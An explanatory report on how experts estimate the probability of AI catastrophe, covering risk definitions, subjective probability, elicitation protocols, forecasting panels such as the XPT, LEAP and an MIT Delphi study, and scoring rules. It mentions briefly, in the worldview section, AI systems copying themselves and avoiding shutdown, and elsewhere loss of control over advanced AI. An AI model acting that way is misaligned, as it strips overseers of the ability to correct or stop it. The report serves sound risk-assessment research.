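# Subjective Risk Measurement in AI and Its Use in Regulation

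## What a subjective risk figure is and what would make it reliable

Subjective risk measurement puts a number on a danger by asking experts how likely they think it is. Engineers and regulators fall back on it when an event has happened rarely or never, which leaves too few past cases to calculate a probability from. The result is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person, or now an AI system, believes that the event will happen.

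Such figures have become common in arguments about artificial intelligence. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes how the shorthand for "probability of doom" went mainstream. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Regulators face less dramatic versions of the same problem. They may have to judge how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, and whether that risk justifies a rule.

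### Risk as a list

A probability on its own is not yet a risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition that risk analysts still use. The analyst asks what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be, and the risk is the whole list of answers:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Here s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage it would do.

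Many people shorten this to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certain death of one person both amount to one expected death, but hardly anyone would regulate them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the scenarios by severity and add up the probabilities starting from the worst, which gives, for each level of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much.

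The list of scenarios is never complete. Critics of a 1975 American study of reactor accidents worried less about the scenarios it included than about the ones it missed. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a last entry, "other", and estimating that too, starting from the fact that nothing in the category has happened so far. This fact is stronger evidence the longer people have been watching. Thousands of reactor-years without a surprise are decent evidence that such events are rare, but a few months with a new AI model provide almost none.

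Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowing boat but a small one on the Queen Elizabeth. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They point out that most published estimates measure only what a model can do, which is the hazard. To estimate the risk, somebody also has to estimate who would misuse the model, what would stop them and how much harm would follow.

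### Counting, theory and judgement

Car insurers estimate the probability of a crash by counting how often similar drivers have crashed. The drivers they treat as similar form the reference class. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay that opposes the use of AI existential risk estimates in government, an insurer's estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which past data it uses, which the business can tolerate.

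The choice gets harder as events get stranger, because every event belongs to many classes. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock illustrated this reference class problem with a Greek exit from the euro. No country had left the currency by 2015, but an analyst could have classed the event with failed negotiations, states withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions, and each class would have given a different frequency. For human extinction through AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. The essay dismisses them all because none bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. That seems right for extinction but is less convincing for more ordinary harms. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) notes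 that cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics, even though attackers' motives and new methods leave much unknown.

A trusted theory can sometimes substitute for the missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones using the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. With data from nuclear weapons tests, they can then work out how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture.

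Estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe rest on judgement, because few disasters have been recorded and there is no theory of this sort to predict them. The systems change from one release to the next, and their makers cannot predict a new one's behaviour from its design. As Touzet and colleagues explain, developers "grow" models out of data and computing power and have no complete blueprint of the result. A model may also behave differently in the outside world than it did in the laboratory. Unlike asteroids, the people involved adapt. A criminal who meets a safeguard looks for a way round it, and a developer who reads an alarming forecast may fix the fault and so falsify the forecast. One reader, commenting beneath the essay, added that climate scientists can compare mitigation with business as usual, but AI companies make their products more controllable in the ordinary course of business,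 so there is no clear baseline without safety work to assign a probability to.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that judgement is not a separate source of probabilities. On this view, a forecaster who appeals to judgement, with neither a reference class nor a theory, is only avoiding explaining how they reached the number. Kaplan and Garrick took nearly the opposite view. They held that probability is the science of handling a lack of data, so a shortage of data is a reason to use it. The essay accepts that people can assign probabilities to unique events. It denies only that numbers with so little support can justify restricting what others do, so the dispute is about how good the numbers are.

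### What "10%" means when nothing repeats

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy worked out the theory of subjective probability independently in the late 1920s. Ramsey saw that introspection could not measure the strength of a belief, since people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. He looked instead at how people act, particularly how they bet.

Gillies's chapter *The subjective theory* describes a way to measure a person's subjective probability, largely following de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). A psychologist asks Mr B to name a price, between 0 and 1, for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow. After he names it, she decides whether to sell him the ticket or buy it from him at that price. He may have to overpay if his price is too high, or sell for too little if it is too low, so his best course is to name what he thinks the ticket is worth.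 That price is his subjective probability of rain. The American statistician Leonard Savage later took up another of Ramsey's ideas and derived probabilities from a person's preferences among options in general, without relying on literal bets.

Bets also show why a person's beliefs have to fit together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, someone believes both a claim and its denial to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and 51 cents for another worth a dollar if it is false. She has then spent $1.02 on two tickets that return exactly $1 together, so she loses two cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. They call degrees of belief coherent if they follow the rules of probability. Anyone whose degrees of belief are incoherent is open to a Dutch book, and a converse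 theorem shows that anyone whose degrees of belief are coherent is safe from one.

Coherence is a weak requirement. If the same woman moves to 0.99 for the claim and 0.01 for its denial, no bookmaker can offer her a set of bets that guarantees she loses money. The same is true if she swaps the two numbers, yet one of those positions must be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* remarks that a coherent person could even be certain that one particular sentence rules the universe. Coherent degrees of belief can be wrong in the same way that consistent ordinary beliefs can be false.

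The betting definition is especially weak for catastrophes. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world at odds that would have won him a million pounds. We can learn little about anyone's beliefs from the price of such a bet, because nobody could collect the winnings. Kaplan and Garrick avoid this problem by defining the probability scale with an imagined basket of well-mixed coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A person who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 10% is claiming to be as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower while blindfolded.

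Most listeners take an expert's probability to be more than a report of the expert's own uncertainty. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, observes that the probabilities people usually meet, such as rain forecasts and surgery odds, come from a well-understood procedure. Listeners assume an expert's figure for AI does too.

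### Chance and ignorance

Two identical risk figures can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Lohn asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. Uncertainty about how the die will land is aleatory, meaning it comes from chance in the process itself, while uncertainty about the three hidden faces is epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. From the visible faces, a reasonable person might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. The real chance could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. Seeing the hidden faces would settle it, but the roll would still be random. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains that more data can improve the description of aleatory uncertainty but does not remove the variability.

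*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the line between chance and ignorance depends on the analyst's model. A gambler treats a coin toss as pure chance, but a physicist who can measure the spin would put part of the uncertainty down to ignorance. Lohn judges that ignorance dominates in AI risk, as do Touzet and colleagues. A 10% estimate based on thousands of cases will not change much with further study, but one based on a hunch might fall to 1% or rise to 50% after a good experiment, so it may be worth running the experiment before a regulator writes the rule. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) describes one remedy from risk science, giving decision-makers a rating of the strength of the knowledge behind the assessment.

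### Four tests of reliability

A regulator can still assess the reliability of a risk figure for a one-off catastrophe, even though nobody can compare the figure with its true value. Independent panels should reach similar figures, the figures should be calibrated, they should change with the evidence, and interested parties should not be able to manipulate them easily.

The theory of subjective probability does not guarantee that panels will agree. Ramsey and de Finetti accepted that reasonable people could assign different probabilities on the same evidence, whereas the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom Kaplan and Garrick quote, held that two reasoners with the same background knowledge must assign the same ones. A regulator need not settle this dispute. If competent panels produce figures that are far apart (Lohn cites a sceptical and a worried group that differed 250-fold), whoever chooses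 the panel effectively sets the rule. Agreement between panels is evidence for a figure only if the panels are independent, and even independent panels may share a mistake. Later panels may not be independent, because their forecasters may simply start from a median already published.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster says the chance of rain is 10%, it rains about one time in ten. Ramsey had already suggested that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. Coherence alone does not require this match with the world. But a calibrated forecast is not always useful. A forecaster who announces the yearly average every morning can be calibrated and still not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Higher rank does not guarantee accuracy either.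 De Finetti used to ask his students and the porter to quote betting prices on Italian football matches, and the porter nearly always did best. Checking calibration takes many settled cases, which forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have. They can only show calibration on related questions, and someone then has to argue that the skill carries over.

Once people agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, they can calculate how far it should move a risk figure. Suppose a panel gives 10% to the claim that a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A trial then produces a result three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A panel that accepts the trial but stays at 10% is ignoring the result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risks in which AI experts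 and practised forecasters tried to persuade one another. The institute reported that "few minds were changed", despite cash incentives for persuasion. Arguments are weaker evidence than observations, so this does not by itself discredit the forecasts, but it fits the suspicion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the figures mostly reflect what people already believed.

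Mr B's psychologist made her procedure resistant to interested parties by hiding whether she would buy or sell. If Mr B had known, he would have adjusted his price in his own favour. People who estimate AI risk usually do know which answer would suit them. A developer gains from a low figure if a high one brings costly safeguards, and a campaigner for restrictions gains from a high one. Harford adds that forecasts also bring attention and reputation, whether or not they come true. Even a panel whose members all answer honestly can be biased if people already worried about AI are the most likely to take up forecasting it. A procedure is resistant to interested parties when the figure stays much the same whoever chooses the experts, words the question and pays for the work.

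## Drawing a probability out of experts, and why panels disagree

Most experts can give a probability of an AI catastrophe within seconds if pressed, but their answer may depend a lot on the phrasing of the question, the last figure they heard or the most senior person in the room. An elicitation procedure tries to limit these influences. The organisers define an event and fix the conditions, choose and train a panel, collect private estimates, let the panel compare reasons, and then ask for estimates again.

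### From a question to a number

The event needs a definition precise enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues) advises organisers to specify the time, place, units and method of measurement. Even careful wording can leave hard cases. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts and forecasters, asked its members in May and June 2026 when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

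The organisers also have to decide what the experts should assume about the rest of the world. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 depends partly on what governments do before then. If the question doesn't specify what governments will do, each expert has to forecast politics as well as technology, and nobody can tell from the answer how much each forecast affected it.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) cites research from many fields in which neither long experience nor a high reputation predicted good judgement under uncertainty, though organisers naturally look for these when choosing a panel. A good judge has to know the subject, adapt that knowledge to an unfamiliar case and express it in numbers, and a distinguished scientist may manage only the first. The paper therefore favours a varied group over a few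 eminent people. Practice questions with known answers help the group get used to the format.

The experts then answer alone. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend holding back most background data until after this round, because people tend to stay close to any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

In the Delphi method, the experts next see one another's answers and reasons without names attached, then revise their own answers, sometimes over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to contradict a famous colleague. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) adds that the exchange exposes misread definitions, so any remaining disagreement is more likely to be real.

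The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi in which experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make a second round of private estimates. The facilitator uses the discussion to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and does not press for agreement. An analyst then combines the second-round estimates mathematically. The protocol grew out of Australian work on biosecurity. Researchers have since used it in political forecasting and, in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, to judge whether social science findings would replicate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks that use AI.

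IDEA's best-known feature is its four-step question, which organisers use mostly for quantities. An expert asked how many serious cyberattacks will happen next year, for example, gives the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number, a best guess, and then a confidence, usually between 50% and 100%, that the true number lies between the two extremes. The extremes come first because an expert who started with a best guess would tend to anchor on it.

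The format is meant to reduce overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow. An expert who is 80% confident in each of ten ranges should capture the truth about eight times. Earlier research found that people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level and an analyst rescaled the ranges afterwards. For a common level of 80%, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues used

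adjusted low = best − (best − low) × 80/c

adjusted high = best + (high − best) × 80/c

where c is the expert's stated confidence in per cent. An expert who guesses 20 attacks, with a range of 10 to 40 and 60% confidence, ends up with a range of about 7 to 47. The straight-line stretch is only a convenience, and experts who dislike the result can change it in the second round.

For the probability of a single event, such as an AI catastrophe, IDEA asks the expert only for a lowest, a highest and a best probability. It drops the fourth step, stating confidence, because most people struggle to say how confident they are in a degree of belief. This is sensible, but it removes both the stated confidence and the rescaling, the parts of the method with the clearest evidence of reducing overconfidence.

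Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the full protocol in 2016 with 76 participants, divided into eight groups. They asked 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count at one site. On the starfish question, where the true figure was 0.14, one participant had entered 60 after confusing starfish numbers with coral cover, and corrected it to 0.6 during the discussion. Another had placed the reef near the wrong town. Across the questions, group averages almost always outperformed individuals, and second-round estimates were better than first-round ones.

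The reef questions had answers within about seven months, except one on stranded turtles, which nobody could score because the reporting method changed. When experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, discussion can still catch a mistake like the misplaced reef, but the organisers cannot check whether the revised estimates are closer to the truth.

### Four panels on AI catastrophe

The 2022 tournament in which few people changed their minds was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It ran from June to October and brought together specialists in AI, biological and nuclear risks, and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster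 put it at 1%. They were furthest apart on AI. The median estimates of extinction through AI were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Answers varied widely around each group's median. The 29 AI experts' estimates for 2100 were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, apart from two much lower answers. Many of the 88 superforecasters gave answers near zero, but those answers differed by many orders of magnitude. Saeri and colleagues cite roughly 3% as the tournament's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI this century, which is the AI experts' median and about eight times the superforecasters'.

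Participants who commented beneath the institute's announcement gave mundane reasons why so few people changed their minds. In the tournament, they debated in writing, in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and one recalled that feedback often took more than a week. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that argument cannot change people's minds about AI risk.

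The institute's next project removed some of these excuses. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an exercise in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the two sides read, forecast, held video calls and looked for questions that might settle their dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

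From start to end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The starting medians give the 250-fold gap that Lohn cites. Persuasion explains little of even this small movement, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

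The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, was much larger and covered a wider range of harms. It ran from September to November 2025 and appeared in June 2026. The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and asked about 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated the severity only of the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first for a "business as usual" world with no new AI-specific safeguards, and then for a world with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safeguards. The study had three rounds, which 214 people completed.

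Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to about 12%, and no risk's average fell below 5%. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, 16.9% to 26.4%, only indicates how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, and individual views varied far more.

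LEAP surveys a standing panel that began in 2025 with over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while with rapid progress it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress by 2030, 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100. The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which matches the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

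### How much of the gap is definition

One panel of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at about 21% for a single type of AI risk, while another puts it at 1% or less for AI as a whole. The two panels use "catastrophe" for very different events.

| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP Wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | More than 1 million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy | Deaths, within five years, of over a tenth of everyone living when the period began |
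| Deaths needed | 1 million, or none if another condition applies | About 800 million |
| What the experts assume | No new AI-specific safeguards | Slow or rapid AI progress |
| Summary figure | Mean | Median |
| Probability by 2030 | 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid |

LEAP's deaths threshold is about 800 times higher than that of the MIT researchers, who also let experts count catastrophes in which nobody dies. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists ten areas of harm, including property damage, toxic content and unequal treatment. The financial threshold is much easier to meet than the deaths threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses would exceed $100 billion over five years, although AI would be responsible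 for only part of them. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks were already doing more damage than that every year.

Another question in the same LEAP wave gives a rough idea of how much the definition matters. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, apparently assuming it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, or 25% if the experts didn't make that assumption. Under this definition, the same panel's figure for roughly the same period was somewhere near the MIT result, rather than 1% or less.

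The definitions could therefore explain nearly all of the gap. They probably explain somewhat less, because 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. LEAP's question also covered AI events of every kind, whereas each MIT figure is for one kind of risk, so the LEAP figure should be higher. But LEAP asked about a single event, while MIT's experts could count slow damage and harm to institutions. Nobody has asked the same panel about both definitions, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

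The choice of average may explain part of the remaining disagreement between panels. If eight experts say 1% and two say 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is almost 11%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts differed sharply on how much weight to give to catastrophic outcomes, which is the kind of disagreement that separates the mean from the median.

People who cite a figure from a study often omit these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The experts had given no separate probability for deaths. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That may be right for a million deaths, but regulators cannot tell from the published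 average how much of the 10% involves deaths and how much involves financial loss. Regulators usually tolerate financial losses far more readily than deaths, so they would need separate figures to compare the result with any limit.

### Wording

Small changes to a question can alter the answers even when the event stays the same. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. When the institute asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. Because the second version added examples as well as changing the format, the format may not explain the whole difference. A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom had already thought about the subject, and on superforecasters, who are used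 to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect much smaller than a millionfold one could still exceed the differences that regulators care about.

Specialists' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers several times since 2016. In 2022 it asked some of them for the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%. It asked others for the chance that an inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and the median was 10%. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. In the group's 2023 survey, the date by which respondents gave even odds was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every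 task, but 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable.

People also misread what kind of answer a question calls for. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The institute had asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened.

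The two can differ considerably. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and who thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it even if it does not. This expert should expect an average share of

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%

and would answer 34 while believing 20. Readers spotted the problem and the institute corrected the report. The original question had a purpose, since the institute can score a forecast of the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". But at least one panellist admitted to having misread it, and nobody knows how many others did, so the correction cannot recover what the experts believed.

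The mistake also matters for Wave 9. An analyst needs to know how likely each scenario is to combine the slow and rapid figures into one overall probability of catastrophe. The 23% is not a probability of rapid progress, though it is easy to mistake for one.

### What experts assume governments will do

In the MIT study, experts' estimated probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by almost half when they assumed pragmatic safeguards instead of business as usual. For competition between developers, it fell from about 17% to 7%. The same experts answered for both scenarios, so the change in assumed policy alone produced these drops. The researchers described the safeguards briefly to avoid anchoring people on particular numbers, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies.

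When organisers don't specify which policies to assume, forecasters make their own assumptions. Some of LEAP's forecasters thought a catastrophe on the scale of 10% of humanity was unlikely because smaller disasters would first lead governments to adopt protective rules. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that a major government would block or limit an AI release by 2030.

A risk estimate that already assumes regulation can mislead a regulator. Suppose a panel puts the risk at 1% because its members expect strict rules, and would have said 5% without them. If the regulator takes the 1% as a sign that rules are unnecessary and doesn't adopt them, the risk will be 5% by the panel's own estimate. To judge a proposed rule, the regulator needs one estimate with the rule and another without it. The MIT study comes closest to providing both, though its safeguards are too vague to represent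 any actual rule.

### Who is invited and who answers

Critics of high estimates often blame selection, since people already worried about AI are the most likely to join a panel and stay until the end. Effective altruism gives unusual attention to extinction risks, and about 42% of the experts in the XPT had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the tournament suggested that specialists who agree to spend months arguing about the end of the world must be unusually open to strange ideas, whereas for superforecasters such a tournament is closer to a normal hobby.

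The MIT panel has similar problems. Some of its members nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and only 163 of them (about 20%) completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues accept that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that people rating only their own field may be particularly alarmed about it.

The way superforecasters are selected may also lower their estimates. They earned the title mostly on questions that resolved within two years, where the safest guess is often that little will change. Selecting for success on such questions may favour people who underrate a new technology. One commenter noted that several forecasters and groups who did well in a 2023 contest gave higher estimates of AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster, but acknowledged that the sample was tiny and that community ties might explain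 the pattern. In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This gives some support to the low figures, though predicting other people's answers is a different skill from forecasting AI.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different groups. Selection may inflate the specialists' figures and deflate the superforecasters'. Nobody has measured either bias, so we can't assume the truth lies halfway between the two. The commenter who raised openness to strange ideas also proposed a useful test, putting equally busy academics from unrelated fields through the same tournament to see what probabilities they give.

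Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts on LEAP's question about an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Their median for 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters seem to be much less alarmed than experts only about extreme outcomes, for which past cases offer the least guidance.

### Worldview

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for forecasting questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their two groups' estimates closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. They also give an example of a fairly informative question for a sceptic who starts at 1% and thinks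 the event in question is 20% likely. The sceptic's estimate falls to 0.4% if the event doesn't happen and rises to 3.4% if it does, which is still far below the concerned group's estimate.

The two groups' long-term forecasts show that much of their dispute about this century is about how fast change will come. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar chances (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) to a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery.

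This reflects different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human being would be hard. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humans to fare badly against something smarter. They were also more willing to trust a multi-step theoretical argument, while the sceptics wanted a demonstration. General outlook seems to matter in the XPT too. People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks, which knowledge of AI alone would be unlikely to explain.

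Better wording won't remove this kind of disagreement, and another round of discussion probably won't either. Whether the disagreement matters depends on the decision. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. If a regulator's limit for the risk of an existential catastrophe this century were one in ten thousand, the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% would both exceed it. If the limit were 1%, only the concerned group's estimate would exceed it, so the regulator's conclusion would depend on which group it had asked.

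## Whether skill at judging rare events can be measured

When one group puts a risk at 0.12% and another puts it at 20%, a regulator might choose between them by checking who has been right before. This works for weather and elections, where results arrive quickly and in large numbers. For catastrophes, it is unclear whether any realistic track record could separate good judges from bad ones.

### Grading a probability

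Tournaments most often use the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives as the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and lower is better. The logarithmic score instead uses the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

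log score = average of ln(p) if the event happened, or ln(1 − p) if it did not

Zero is again perfect, but all other scores are negative, so higher is better.

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. If the grade were the plain gap between p and o, a forecaster who believed 10% would expect a gap of 0.18 from saying so and only 0.10 from saying zero, and would do better to lie. Under the Brier score, someone who believes q and says p expects

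q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. Under the log score, the expected result is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when p equals q. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) calls a rule strictly proper if only the forecaster's honest probability gives the best expected score. Both of these rules are strictly proper.

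Proper rules can still disagree about who forecast better. Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same four questions:

| | Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Happened | 70% | 99% |
| Question 2 | Did not happen | 30% | 1% |
| Question 3 | Did not happen | 30% | 1% |
| Question 4 | Happened | 10% | 1% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.270 | 0.245 |
| Log score (higher is better) | | −0.84 | −1.16 |

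Ben wins under the Brier score because he was nearly certain and right on three questions. Ann wins under the log score because it penalizes Ben more heavily for giving only 1% to an event that happened. If he had given it 0.01%, his Brier penalty on that question would have risen only from 0.98 to just under 1, but his log score would have fallen from −4.6 to −9.2. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends log scoring for this reason. Under that rule, a forecaster who calls an event impossible and is wrong scores minus infinity, which no later score can offset.

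### Calibration and sorting

A good Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose two forecasters each judge the same twenty events, five of which happen. The first gives every event a 25% chance. The second gives a 10% chance to ten events, one of which happens, and a 40% chance to the other ten, four of which happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better score (0.165 against 0.1875) because she can partly sort the likely events from the unlikely ones.

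Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, describe skill at telling events from non-events by how many false alarms a forecaster raises to catch a given share of events. In their rough illustration, ordinary forecasters who catch half of the events also raise the alarm on 31% of non-events, while superforecasters do so on only 16%. That is a large improvement when events are fairly common. But if only one case in a thousand were a real threat, a forecaster with the superforecasters' rates would still raise about 320 false alarms for each threat caught.

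A regulator who only wants to rank risks needs forecasters who can put them in the right order, but one who compares an estimated probability with a fixed limit also needs the forecasters to be calibrated. A forecaster can rank every danger correctly and still give probabilities that are all ten times too high.

### The case against any track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no track record can validate an estimate of extinction from AI. Their essay also discusses what governments owe the people they restrict, but this argument is about evidence.

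Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the reference class problem, which affects whoever grades the forecasts as much as the forecaster. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it, because skill at forecasting elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is equally weak evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction from AI.

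Rarity also makes a forecaster's record less informative. Suppose one forecaster puts a risk at 1%, another puts it at one in a million, and the first has the better record. The first may be better at everyday questions but still overestimate rare dangers ten-thousandfold. Even if rarity were no problem, nobody could score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction.

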